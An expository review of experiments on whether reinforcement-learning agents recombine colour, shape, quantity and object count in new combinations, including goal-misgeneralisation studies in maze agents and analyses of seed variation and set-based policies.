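In one task, the agent puts objects on a bed. In the original version, the agent learned to lift every small object in a 3D room and to put about 20 of them on a bed or a tray. It then put ten other objects, which it had only ever lifted, in the right place more than 90% of the time. To match the grid world, the researchers cut the task down to ten objects. The agent practised putting three of them on the bed and was tested on the other seven.

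| What changed | Task | Test accuracy | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world to 3D world | Find colour and shape | 0.91 to 0.97 (not significant) | Viewpoint, controls, look of the objects |
| Grid world to 3D room | Put on bed | 0.40 to 0.63 | Viewpoint, controls, look of the objects |
| Fixed view to agent-centred view, both in the grid | Put on bed | 0.40 to 0.60 | Part of the room goes out of sight |
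| One still image to a moving agent | Find colour and shape | 0.80 to 1.00 | Way of learning, distance from the objects |
| 6 to 40 words practised with "not" | Find what is not named | 0.40 to 0.60 | Little |
| 40 to 100 words practised with "not" | Find what is not named | 0.60 to 0.78 | Which objects the agent practised on |

Moving from the grid to the 3D room significantly raised the score on the bed task, from 0.40 to 0.63, but the two worlds differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause. Hill and colleagues' test of an agent-centred view is much more informative because it kept the flat grid and its simple shapes and changed only the picture, which scrolled to keep the agent in the middle. That raised the score to 0.60, most of the way to the 3D result.

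Keeping the agent in the middle of the view could help because it leaves the network fewer cases to learn. In a fixed view of a 9 × 9 grid, the agent and its target can occupy 81 × 80 = 6,480 pairs of squares, and the network has to learn the right move for each. When the agent is always in the middle, only the target's position relative to the agent matters, and there are at most 17 × 17 − 1 = 288 such positions, even if the whole room stays in view. What the agent learns by carrying a few objects to the bed then applies to many more situations.

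The scrolling picture covered only 5 × 5 squares, so it also hid part of the room, and an agent that has to remember what it can't see might learn more robustly. Hill and colleagues checked this with a larger scrolling picture that kept everything in view. The agent scored 0.64, about the same as the 0.60 it scored with the smaller picture. They also wondered whether the fixed view did badly because a carried object covered the agent and hid its location, but making the agent visible behind the object didn't help. These controls leave the agent-centred view as the most likely cause of the difference.

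The best-isolated cause in the study is a camera that follows the agent, which a flat world of simple shapes can also have. This supports a narrower claim than the one about rich environments. Hill and colleagues report the agent-centred view only for the bed task, which tests the pairing of a verb with an object, so it is unclear whether the view helps with new pairs of colour and shape.

In the comparison with still images, a classifier with nearly the same network as the agent saw the first frame of each episode and had to say whether the target was on the left or the right. It scored 0.80 on new pairs of colour and shape, while the moving agent scored 1.00. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of views the agent gets as it moves, which works like extra training data.

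That explanation is plausible, but the agent had other advantages. It learned from reward, while the classifier learned from correct answers. In both training and testing, the agent could also walk up to the objects before choosing, whereas the classifier had to judge them from across the room. Even on familiar pairs, the classifier reached only 0.95. Training the classifier on many frames from the agent's walks, but still testing it on first frames, would separate the effect of varied views from the effect of being able to take a closer look.

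### Why "not" first made things worse

The agents that had practised "not" with only six words scored 0.40 on new words, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned "not a box" as a list of other objects. That would explain why they couldn't apply "not" to new words, but not why they did worse than guessing.

A likely reason is that each agent had also practised finding every object by name, so it had earned many rewards for going to a teddy when it heard "teddy". With no general meaning for "not", the familiar noun could still draw it to the teddy. The pull need not be strong. If the agent goes to the named object in a share p of the trials and guesses in the rest, its score is

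(1 − p) / 2

so a score of 0.40 needs p = 0.2, or one trial in five.

Practice with 40 words raised the score to 0.60. The 40 words include the original six, so this step shows fairly clearly the effect of practising on more objects. Practice with 100 words raised the score to 0.78, but this effect is less clear because the 100 words come from a different list, mostly of household things, that omits many of the 40. The new list also includes "pillow" and "toilet tissue", and the test objects include a cushion and a toilet roll, so some of the improvement may come from practising on objects that resemble those in the test.

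Agents with more words did slightly worse in training, where accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.91, so better mastery of the training task cannot explain the improvement. In the 3D room, agents also did better on the bed task after practising with more objects, scoring over 0.90 with about 20 and 0.63 with three, although the two versions of the task differed in other ways. The number of different objects an agent practises a word on seems to matter at least as much as how realistic the world is.

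### Teaching colour and shape separately

Instructions can also differ in what they require the agent to ignore. An agent told to find a "black cube" can learn what black cubes look like as a whole. If it is told only "black", it has to accept black objects of every shape, which should push it to treat colour separately from shape.

Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, tested whether such training helps. They used five colours and five shapes, trained agents on 20 of the 25 pairs and held out the other five, which included each colour and each shape once. Each room contained four objects. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the target and lost points for bumping into other objects or walls. The researchers counted how many episodes an agent needed to average at least 9 points.

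Agents trained only on pairs needed about 67,000 episodes to reach this level on the training pairs and 95,000 on the held-out pairs. A test at 67,000 episodes would therefore have underestimated how well they could learn to handle new pairs.

Other agents trained on single words first, and then needed only 600 episodes of pairs to reach the standard on the training pairs and 5,500 to reach it on the held-out pairs. Lin and colleagues describe these as 100-fold and 20-fold speed-ups. But the training on single words took 168,000 episodes, so the agents needed about 173,500 in total to reach the standard on held-out pairs, nearly twice as many as agents that trained on pairs from the start. This fits the result of Hermann and colleagues, whose agents also learned to handle held-out pairs sooner without training on single words first.

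Single-word training did help in a harder test. After training agents on single objects only, Lin and colleagues asked them for targets made of two shapes in one colour, such as a red sphere with a red cylinder. The table gives the average reward on combinations that did not overlap with the training pairs.

| Training | Episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −36.5 |
| Pairs | 67,400 | −5.1 |
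| Pairs | 168,600 | −23.2 |
| Single words | 168,000 | −4.0 |
| Single words, then pairs | 168,600 | 5.6 |

The last row and the result for 168,600 episodes of pairs make a properly controlled comparison, because the amount of training is equal and only its content differs. The last row has an advantage of 29 points. But the agents trained on pairs got much worse between 67,400 and 168,600 episodes, and nobody knows why. Compared with their result at 67,400 episodes, the advantage is 11 points, which is still large. Because each condition had three agents, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

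Lin and colleagues conclude that agents trained on pairs learn to break instructions into their parts, but another of their results makes this less certain. When given a single word, agents trained on pairs for 67,400 episodes averaged only 0.4 points on familiar objects and 3.1 on new ones, while agents that had also trained on single words averaged 8.7 and 7.6. An agent that had cleanly separated "black" from "cube" might be expected to follow "black" alone. However, a single word leaves part of the input blank, which the agents trained only on pairs had never encountered, so their low scores may be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

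How an agent receives its instructions also matters. In these experiments, agents received colour and shape as two separate codes, so the designers had already split the instruction for them. Lin and colleagues also tried two pretrained text networks. Agents using CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, reached the standard on held-out pairs after about 73,000 episodes, faster than with the separate codes. Agents using BERT, which learned from text alone, had not reached it after 200,000. The researchers found that CLIP's encodings of the 25 instructions are neatly arranged by colour and shape, while BERT's overlap. So a pretrained language component can help or hinder recombination, depending on what it learned from.

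### Counting words and positions

A follow-up, *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments* (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025), extends the test from colours to quantities and positions. Agents received instructions such as "few yellow cubes", where "few" means two or three, "some" four to six and "many" seven to nine. Other instructions used "this", "that", "these" and "those", which depend on how far the objects are from a human figure in the room. A second task used eight prepositions, such as "above" and "behind".

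The held-out combinations paired a familiar determiner (a word like "few" or "those") or preposition with a familiar shape. Once agents succeeded in 80% of training episodes, the researchers tested them on these combinations without further training. Success rates were between 76% and 79%, only slightly below the training rate. Choosing at random among the four targets would succeed 25% of the time.

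The preposition results show why training scores should be reported with test scores. Agents that faced all eight prepositions at once had not learned the task after 3.5 million episodes, so their score of 24.8% on the held-out combinations provides no evidence about recombination. Agents that began with two or four prepositions learned all eight and scored 76% on new combinations.

The choice of distractors weakens these results. In the determiner task, one distractor has the right determiner with a random colour and shape, one has the right colour and shape with a random determiner, and one is random throughout. Consider an agent that ignores shape and uses only the determiner and the colour. It goes wrong mainly when the distractor with the right determiner also happens to have the right colour. If the simulator draws colours and shapes evenly, this occurs in 4 of 24 cases, and the agent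 then has to guess. It would still score

1 − (1/6 × 1/2) ≈ 92%

The experiment holds out pairings of determiner and shape, but every determiner appears in training with every colour, so the test contains nothing new for an agent that ignores shape. The agents scored less than 92% and may well have used shape, but their overall success rate cannot prove it. Testing them with distractors that differ from the target only in shape would show whether they did.

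The researchers also combined determiners and prepositions in one instruction, which allows 160,000 combinations. An agent that had already learned the prepositions reached 53% after another 100,000 episodes in the combined task. Because of this extra training, the result is not zero-shot and instead measures fast adaptation to longer instructions.

### Yellow squares and red squares

Some agents in simulated worlds have recombined colour and shape less easily. The best-known counterexample comes from gSCAN, a benchmark that Ruis and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020). A model receives a map of a grid world containing several coloured shapes, along with a command such as "walk to the red square cautiously", and must produce the full sequence of actions. It learns by copying correct sequences. *When Can Transformers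 Ground and Compose* (2022) reports about 350,000 of them.

Two of the tests concern colour and shape, and they hold out different things. In the yellow-square test, yellow squares are the target 16,725 times in training, but the commands for them never mention colour and use phrases such as "the small square" instead. The test asks for "the yellow square". The object and both words are familiar, but the model has never had to connect that phrase with that object.

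In the red-square test, a red square is never the target during training. The model has walked to red circles and blue squares, and must now walk to a red square. This resembles the red-hat test in Hill and colleagues' work.

The baseline, a standard network that turns one sequence into another, scored 23.5% on red squares. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) lists its average on yellow squares as 55%, with a standard deviation of 39 points. If that figure comes from three training runs, as the red-square figure does, the best and worst runs must have differed by at least 68 points. With the same training data, the network's results ranged from near success to near failure depending on the random start.

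The 23.5% score on gSCAN and the 91% that Hill and colleagues' agents achieved in their grid world measure different things. In gSCAN, an answer counts only if every action is right, so a model that finds the red square but takes one wrong step scores zero. Hill and colleagues' agents only had to reach the right one of two objects, so guessing would have scored 50%. gSCAN also has only four colours, compared with Hill and colleagues' ten, and its models learn by copying sequences of actions, while Hill and colleagues' agents learned by acting and earning rewards. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

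Changing the network while staying within gSCAN gives a clearer comparison. The other three results in the same 2020 comparison are between 80% and 81% on red squares and between 86% and 99% on yellow squares. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that a general-purpose Transformer did well on most of gSCAN's tests and beat more specialised designs. Their model uses cross-modal attention, which links each word to the relevant parts of the grid and each part of the grid to the relevant words.

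These models succeeded in the same flat grid world where the baseline had failed. A high score on new pairs of colour and shape therefore doesn't require a rich environment, and the grid's simplicity can't fully explain the baseline's failure. Hill and colleagues raised scores by improving the experience given to a fixed network, and the later work on gSCAN raised them by improving the network without changing its experience, so scores depend on both. The new networks were still unreliable, since one of the red-square results near 80% had a standard deviation of 25 points.

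High scores on gSCAN may also overstate what the models learned. *ReaSCAN* (2021) points out that the yellow-square test does not guarantee that a model needs both words to find the target. If the grid contains only one square, a model can ignore "yellow" and walk to the square, as it did thousands of times in training. A model can also ignore word order, because gSCAN commands can be understood without it. *ReaSCAN* uses longer commands with relative clauses, and its tests require a model to use the parts of a command together.

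Qiu and colleagues also concluded that gSCAN needed harder tasks, and added commands that depend on relations between objects. They traced many of their model's remaining errors to new combinations of words that would be difficult whatever the grid contained. They were surprised by how much data the models needed for such a narrow range of commands. Measuring how much of the progress on yellow squares is real recombination would require a separate score for grids that contain a second square in another colour, because a model that ignores "yellow" can only guess there.

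## Maze agents that must choose between colour and shape

Most of the agents in the previous section received an instruction that named their target. An agent can also learn what to look for from reward alone. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent this way in computer-generated mazes. Each maze contained a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and the agent earned a reward for reaching it.

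The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, so the agent could follow either colour or shape. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

This is a cue-conflict test of an agent trained on only one combination, compared with four in the collecting game's diagonal set. It measures which attribute of the one familiar object guides the agent's behaviour. It does not measure combinatorial generalisation in the strict sense, because the agent had never seen red lines or gems.

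### Keeping the skill but pursuing something else

Langosco and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal when it still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something other than what its designer intended. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible.

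Both failures lead to a low reward, so distinguishing them requires looking at the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues do this formally by comparing two explanations of the path. One treats it as the work of an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as the output of a fixed policy with no aim. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if the test reward is low and, on average,

P(path | pursuing some reward) > P(path | no aim)

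A test in a small grid compared two explanations of a policy's path, one in which the policy had an aim and one in which it had none. Each explanation was scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the path, so a lower score means a better fit. When a policy walked to the place where the goal used to be, the scores were 14.1 with an aim and 30 without, so the policy counts as goal-directed. When a policy had memorised one route and got lost after starting elsewhere, the scores were 72 with an aim and 69 without, which slightly favours the explanation with no aim.

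They did not calculate these probabilities for the yellow-line agent, but its behaviour clearly resembles the first case. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it navigated unfamiliar mazes and usually reached the same one of the two objects. An agent that had lost its skill would have wandered and reached both about equally often. The 89% therefore measures a preference, meaning the agent's tendency to reach one object rather than the other.

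### Lines that disappeared

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found flaws in the original images. The program draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels but shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in a 25 × 25 maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in 20%. The gem and the line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

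A rough calculation shows how much the disappearing objects could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference and goes to whichever object is visible, choosing at random if both or neither are. If the objects disappear independently, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. The agent would reach the gem first in

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 65%

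of trials. The flaw therefore exaggerates the preference for colour, but it probably doesn't account for all of the 89%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the lines and gems in pure colours and used only 5 × 5 mazes, in which both shapes stayed visible. They also removed dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. These changes cut training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, which made it practical to train more than a thousand agents.

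The first experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number used to generate a network's starting weights and its training mazes. The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. Trained agents took about four steps on average, while an agent moving at random took 96, so a short path indicated that an agent could still navigate well.

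An agent that always heads for one object will sometimes step on the other along the way. To measure how often, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible one first in about 20% of trials. A score of 80% therefore counts as a full preference. Scores above 80% suggest that the agent avoids the other object.

Most of the 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several were just as skilful but had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem, but others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither line is yellow.

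### Yellow through two channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. The values run from 0 to 255, and pure yellow is 255 in red, 255 in green and 0 in blue.

On a black background, an agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for bright pixels in either the red or the green channel. Both methods earn the full reward in training, so training favours neither. They give different results when the colours change, because a red line is completely dark in the green channel, as is a green line in the red channel.

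| Test | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Yellow gem or green line | Only the gem visible | Both visible |
| Red line or green line | Only the red line visible | Only the green line visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't detect a red line, so it will go to a yellow gem instead. To an observer, this looks like a preference for yellow. If the same agent goes to a green line instead of the gem, it looks like a preference for shape, even though the agent still detects objects in the same way.

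The mazes in the first experiment had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, which could make a line easier to find in some channels than in others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

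The researchers conclude that the agents misgeneralise mainly through colour. But colour channels alone can't explain why some agents chose the green line over the yellow gem. Both objects are equally bright in the green channel, and the gem matches the training colour exactly, so an agent that uses this channel must favour the line for another reason, most likely its shape or a related cue such as the number of bright pixels. The channel an agent uses may determine which objects it can detect, with shape helping it choose between them.

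### What the channels leave unexplained

If the explanation is right, agents that choose the green line over the red line should also choose the yellow gem over the red line, since both choices follow from using the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second, a correlation of about 0.75.

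The relationship was weaker than they expected. Random error in the tests can't explain much of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 mazes per agent the standard error of each score is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of the scatter may come from agents that use the red channel. They detect both the gem and the red line, so their choice depends on something else. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which makes sense if it had learned to look for lines and had a weaker preference for green.

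The 56% may also be weaker evidence for the channel explanation than it seems. The red line appears in both tests, so an agent that responds weakly to red lines for any reason will score high on both. A more direct test would be to blank out one channel of the image and see which agents can still find the yellow line.

In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the target appeared only in the red channel. They expected all the agents to generalise in the same way. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

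One possible reason is that some agents avoid green. Given a choice between a red line and a green or blue one, some agents picked the red line more than 80% of the time, which suggests they were avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. Yellow also contains green, so some agents might avoid a yellow line and choose the gem instead.

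### One agent in 512

To look for rarer differences between seeds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects.

All 512 agents went through the same training procedure, but only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilful. Two others did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than a randomly moving agent when both lines used only one channel, and one lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines.

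The researchers found these cases by searching through more than 11,000 measurements, so it isn't surprising that some were extreme. Each score comes from 1,000 mazes, so the large differences are still real. Their frequency is uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

Most experiments would miss such an agent. If one seed in 512 produces it, a researcher who trains five agents has about a 99% chance of missing it, and one who trains 100 has an 82% chance. Averages over a few seeds can show what usually happens but provide little information about rare results.

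Seeds also change preferences in image classifiers. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested whether each copy matched a new object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. The copies matched by shape 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, although their accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost identical. A second network that used a classifier's output inherited that classifier's preference.

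### Which choice is wrong?

The goal in training was always both yellow and a line, so nothing in the training signal makes either choice at the test an error. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the yellow-line result as goal misgeneralisation *if* the agent is meant to collect lines. If the designer wanted yellow objects, the same agent generalised correctly.

One remedy is to vary the colour of the line in training and add distractors. If the line is sometimes red or green, an agent that goes only to yellow objects will miss it and lose reward. But if each maze contains only one object, the agent could still learn to go to anything that isn't part of the maze, and it would then have no reason to choose a red line over a yellow gem. Placing a yellow gem that earns nothing beside a yellow line that earns a reward would make the reward depend on shape.

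A model by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shows why such a distractor should help. The model gives each colour and shape a value that changes during training. Suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability g, the distractor with probability d and neither with probability n, so that g + d + n = 1. Each step of training raises the values of the goal's features in proportion to 1 − g and lowers those of the distractor's features in proportion to d. If the features don't influence one another, a colour that both objects share changes in proportion to

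(1 − g) − d = n

If g and d are both 0.45, n is 0.1. In relative terms, the value of "line" then rises by 0.55 and the value of "gem" falls by 0.45, but the value of "yellow" rises by only 0.1. Once the agent always reaches one of the two objects, the value of "yellow" stops rising.

Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained with them. The average divergence between predicted and observed choices was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for random guessing. This supports the model in general, but it isn't specific to distractors that share the goal's colour.

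### Experiments that varied the goal

Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on lines of several colours at once. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied something else or used a different task.

Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a goal in the video game CoinRun, where the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

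A small share of informative episodes may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows, both in theory and in grid worlds with randomly drawn levels, that an agent trained to maximise average reward can still learn the wrong goal. For example, if only one maze in 1,000 distinguishes colour from shape, an agent that follows the wrong attribute loses at most 0.1% of its average reward. The paper finds that choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns, helps because regret is high in those rare mazes. This method was more robust, but it did not always find the best policy.

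*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing varied colours. An agent learned single words in a simulated room with two objects. A shape word such as "pencil" could refer to a pencil of any colour, and a colour word to an object of any shape. The agent also learned a nonsense word that always referred to a black pencil. In the test, it heard this word and had to choose between a pencil in a new colour and a new object in black.

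| Other words learned in training | Preference in the test |
|---|---|
| 8 colour words | Strongly colour |
| 8 colour words and 8 shape words | Colour |
| 20 shape words | Shape |

Learning words that referred only to shape therefore changed how the agent interpreted a word that could have meant either colour or shape. But the last row has more shape words and no colour words, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. The agent trained on the even mixture still preferred colour, which suggests that balanced training does not guarantee balanced behaviour on ambiguous cases. Hill, Clark and colleagues suggest that colour is easier for the agent to use because it is directly in the pixel values, while shape has to be learned.

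Brown and Young trained an agent in two stages, first to reach a red diamond and then to reach a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it preferred crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Across their agents, a feature that stayed the same in both stages gained value and reduced learning about the feature that changed. Keeping the shape and changing the colour should therefore strengthen the preference for that shape. The order of the stages also mattered when the two goals shared a feature.

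### When shape wins

Brown and Young trained each agent on one of 12 objects in 8 × 8 mazes, then tested it on pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes. Before any second stage of training, the agents tended to follow shape more than colour, the opposite of the yellow-line result.

The preference depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young's model captures this by estimating how strongly each feature affects learning: 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. It also estimates how features influence one another. Leaving out a small starting value and giving the training goal a value of 1, the fitted numbers imply the following values for other objects:

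| Training goal | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.63 | Red ring: 0.25 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 0.42 | Red ring: 0.47 |

Whether a maze agent prefers colour or shape therefore depends on which colour and shape it trained on, and on how clearly each appears in the image. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 × 16 pixels, whereas the objects in Langosco and colleagues' mazes covered only one to four pixels when they were visible at all. With so few pixels, a line and a gem are hard to tell apart. The networks and colours also differed, so image size may not be the only reason for the opposite results.

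Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. Their averages over many agents are fairly reliable, but the results for individual agents, such as the one trained on a red diamond, could change with another seed.

### Larger models

Recent work on larger models does not show a consistent preference either. As described earlier, Qi and colleagues' six pretrained robot policies followed colour more often than object type. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, found a moderate preference for shape in three general-purpose models that accept images and text. For example, after seeing a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", the models would usually call a yellow cube a "dax". In these naming tasks, the preference was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions.

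Allen and colleagues also varied the colour of the examples. When one of the models, Gemini 1.5, received three objects of the same shape in different colours, it was somewhat more likely to extend their name to other objects of that shape. The researchers call this only a hint, because the results were noisy. The examples were in the prompt and did not change the model's weights, so the experiment is weak evidence of how varied colours would affect training.

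Two robot studies examine colour without making it compete with shape. *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (2025) compares a grasping policy trained only on red toys with one trained on toys in four colours. Training on four colours raised success on real objects by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the comparison. This modest gain does not show which object either policy would choose when colour and shape conflict. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) traces colour bias in one robot system partly to the language it generates while planning. The system might call the same object a "block" one time and a "red block" another, and these differences affected the later steps.

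None of these studies repeats the 100-seed experiment with a large policy, which would be expensive because the pretraining seed may matter too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with seven pretraining seeds and 14 fine-tuning seeds for each. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the final networks generalised. Even networks with almost the same pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well pretraining has gone, differed widely in generalisation. The experiment did not test colour against shape, but if preferences behave in the same way, repeating only the fine-tuning of one pretrained robot policy would miss most of the variation between seeds.

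## Agents that meet a different number of objects

A new number of objects, unlike a new colour or shape, changes how much an agent has to take in. Experiments that vary the number of objects test three abilities that are easy to confuse.

Suppose an agent has trained only in rooms with two or three objects. A room with three objects in a new mix of colours and shapes tests recombination at a familiar count, while a room with six tests extrapolation, even if the agent knows every object. An instruction such as "collect the three red cubes" makes the count part of the goal, so the agent has to work out how many cubes there are. The other two tests often don't require counting. For example, an agent that has to push every cube to a marked place can move six cubes one at a time without counting them.

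### Why a longer list of objects breaks a network

Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, trained an agent to follow instructions such as "grasp red cat" in a flat world with three objects. The program describes each object with 39 numbers: 32 for its type, three for its colour, two for its position, one for its size and one for whether the agent is holding it. The simplest input for a network is the three descriptions placed end to end, a list of 117 numbers.

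A standard network has separate weights for every number in its input, so a fourth object would add 39 numbers for which it has no weights. If the designer reserves empty places and fills them with zeros during training, the weights for those places stay at their random starting values, because training does not adjust a weight whose input is always zero. The order of the list also matters, because what the network learns about a red cat in the first place does not automatically apply to a red cat in the third. Six objects can be listed in 720 orders.

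A policy can avoid both problems by treating the scene as a set. It passes each object through the same small network and then, as mentioned earlier, sums or averages the results. Karch and colleagues use a sum:

action = F( Σᵢ f(objectᵢ ⊙ g) )

Here g is a list of numbers computed from the instruction, and ⊙ multiplies each one by the matching number in the object's description, so the word "red" can strengthen some features and weaken others. The network f is the same for every object, and F turns the total into a movement.

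The choice of operation matters. Suppose f returns (1, 0) for a red object and (0, 1) for a blue one.

| Room | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 red, 1 blue | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 1) |
| 4 red, 2 blue | (4, 2) | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 1) |

The sum preserves the number of objects, but in a crowded room the inputs it gives F can be far outside the range seen in training. The average and the maximum discard the number, so they stay within that range. A policy that uses the average may therefore cope well with six objects but be unable to tell two red cubes from four.

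Attention is a more flexible kind of average. Each object i gives every object j a score for relevance, and the network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

result(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × value(j)

Softmax attention works for any number of objects, but extra objects can reduce the weight on the relevant one. If one cube has a score of 2 and the others have 0, that cube gets 79% of the weight among three objects, 60% among six and 40% among twelve. With a score of 5, it would still get 93% among twelve. An agent trained with few objects can do well without learning such large score differences, so its performance may decline gradually as objects are added.

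### New sets and larger sets

Rearranging a familiar number of objects in a new combination seems to be the easiest of the three tests. In *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang, 2021), a simulated robot arm worked with three objects at a time, drawn from a pool of four. It trained on three of the four possible sets and rearranged the objects in the fourth about as well as in the ordinary three-object task.

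The design favoured the agent, because any three of the four sets together contain every pair of objects. The agent also moved the objects one after another and received their positions directly, so it didn't have to find them in an image. The result shows that a set-based policy isn't tied to particular sets, but it provides little evidence about sparser training.

Karch and colleagues also tested larger sets. After training with three objects, their agent still performed reasonably well on familiar instructions with up to ten, but its success on held-out instructions fell quickly as they added objects. The researchers suggest varying the number of objects in training, since the sum passed to F changes with that number.

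At the familiar count of three, the agent handled new pairings such as "grasp red tree" well. It failed on instructions containing "flower", a word it had never encountered, even when they also contained a familiar colour word, as in "grasp red flower". Karch and colleagues point out that an unknown word disturbs the network's encoding of the whole sentence. More basically, the agent receives each type of object as an arbitrary code, so it could only work out which of the 32 codes "flower" stands for by elimination. The agent failed to extrapolate to a new word, which doesn't show that it had tied "red" to particular objects.

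### Three cubes in training, six in the test

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained a simulated arm to push coloured cubes to the places shown in a goal image, using camera images as input. A pretrained encoder first breaks each image into 24 "particles", each with a position, a size and a few numbers for its appearance. A Transformer, a network built from attention layers, then relates the particles to one another and to those in the goal image.

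The agent trained with three cubes at a time, drawn from six colours, and met between one and six in the test.

| Cubes | All cubes in place | Share of cubes in place | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | −0.162 |
| 2 | 96% | 98% | −0.154 |
| 3 (training) | 84% | 94% | −0.175 |
| 4 | 72% | 91% | −0.213 |
| 5 | 57% | 88% | −0.245 |
| 6 | 40% | 83% | −0.294 |

The success rate exaggerates the decline in how reliably the agent places each cube, because an episode counts as a success only if every cube is in place. If the cubes didn't affect one another, an 84% success rate with three cubes would mean that the agent placed each cube correctly about 94% of the time. With the same reliability, it would complete 0.94⁶, or about 70%, of the episodes with six cubes. It completed 40%, so about 14 percentage points of the fall come from the stricter requirement and about 30 from poorer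 handling of each cube.

The return, which measures how far the cubes are from their goals on average over the episode, falls roughly in a straight line. Haramati and colleagues connect this with a theorem about the agent's Q-function, its estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. The theorem assumes that the true Q-function is an average over objects of attention-weighted values, and that the learned one has the same form. It also assumes that, for every count from 1 to M, the learned values are within ε of the true ones and the attention weights within δ. With k extra objects,

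error ≤ 3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) × δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The bound grows linearly with k, but the theorem covers only values of k up to M − 1. From three cubes it therefore reaches five, and the test with six is outside it.

The bound is also loose. The agent used γ = 0.98, so for five cubes the bound is 3ε + 850δ. The theorem scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no Q-value can exceed 50. If the attention weights are off by more than about 0.06, the bound is above 50 and adds no information.

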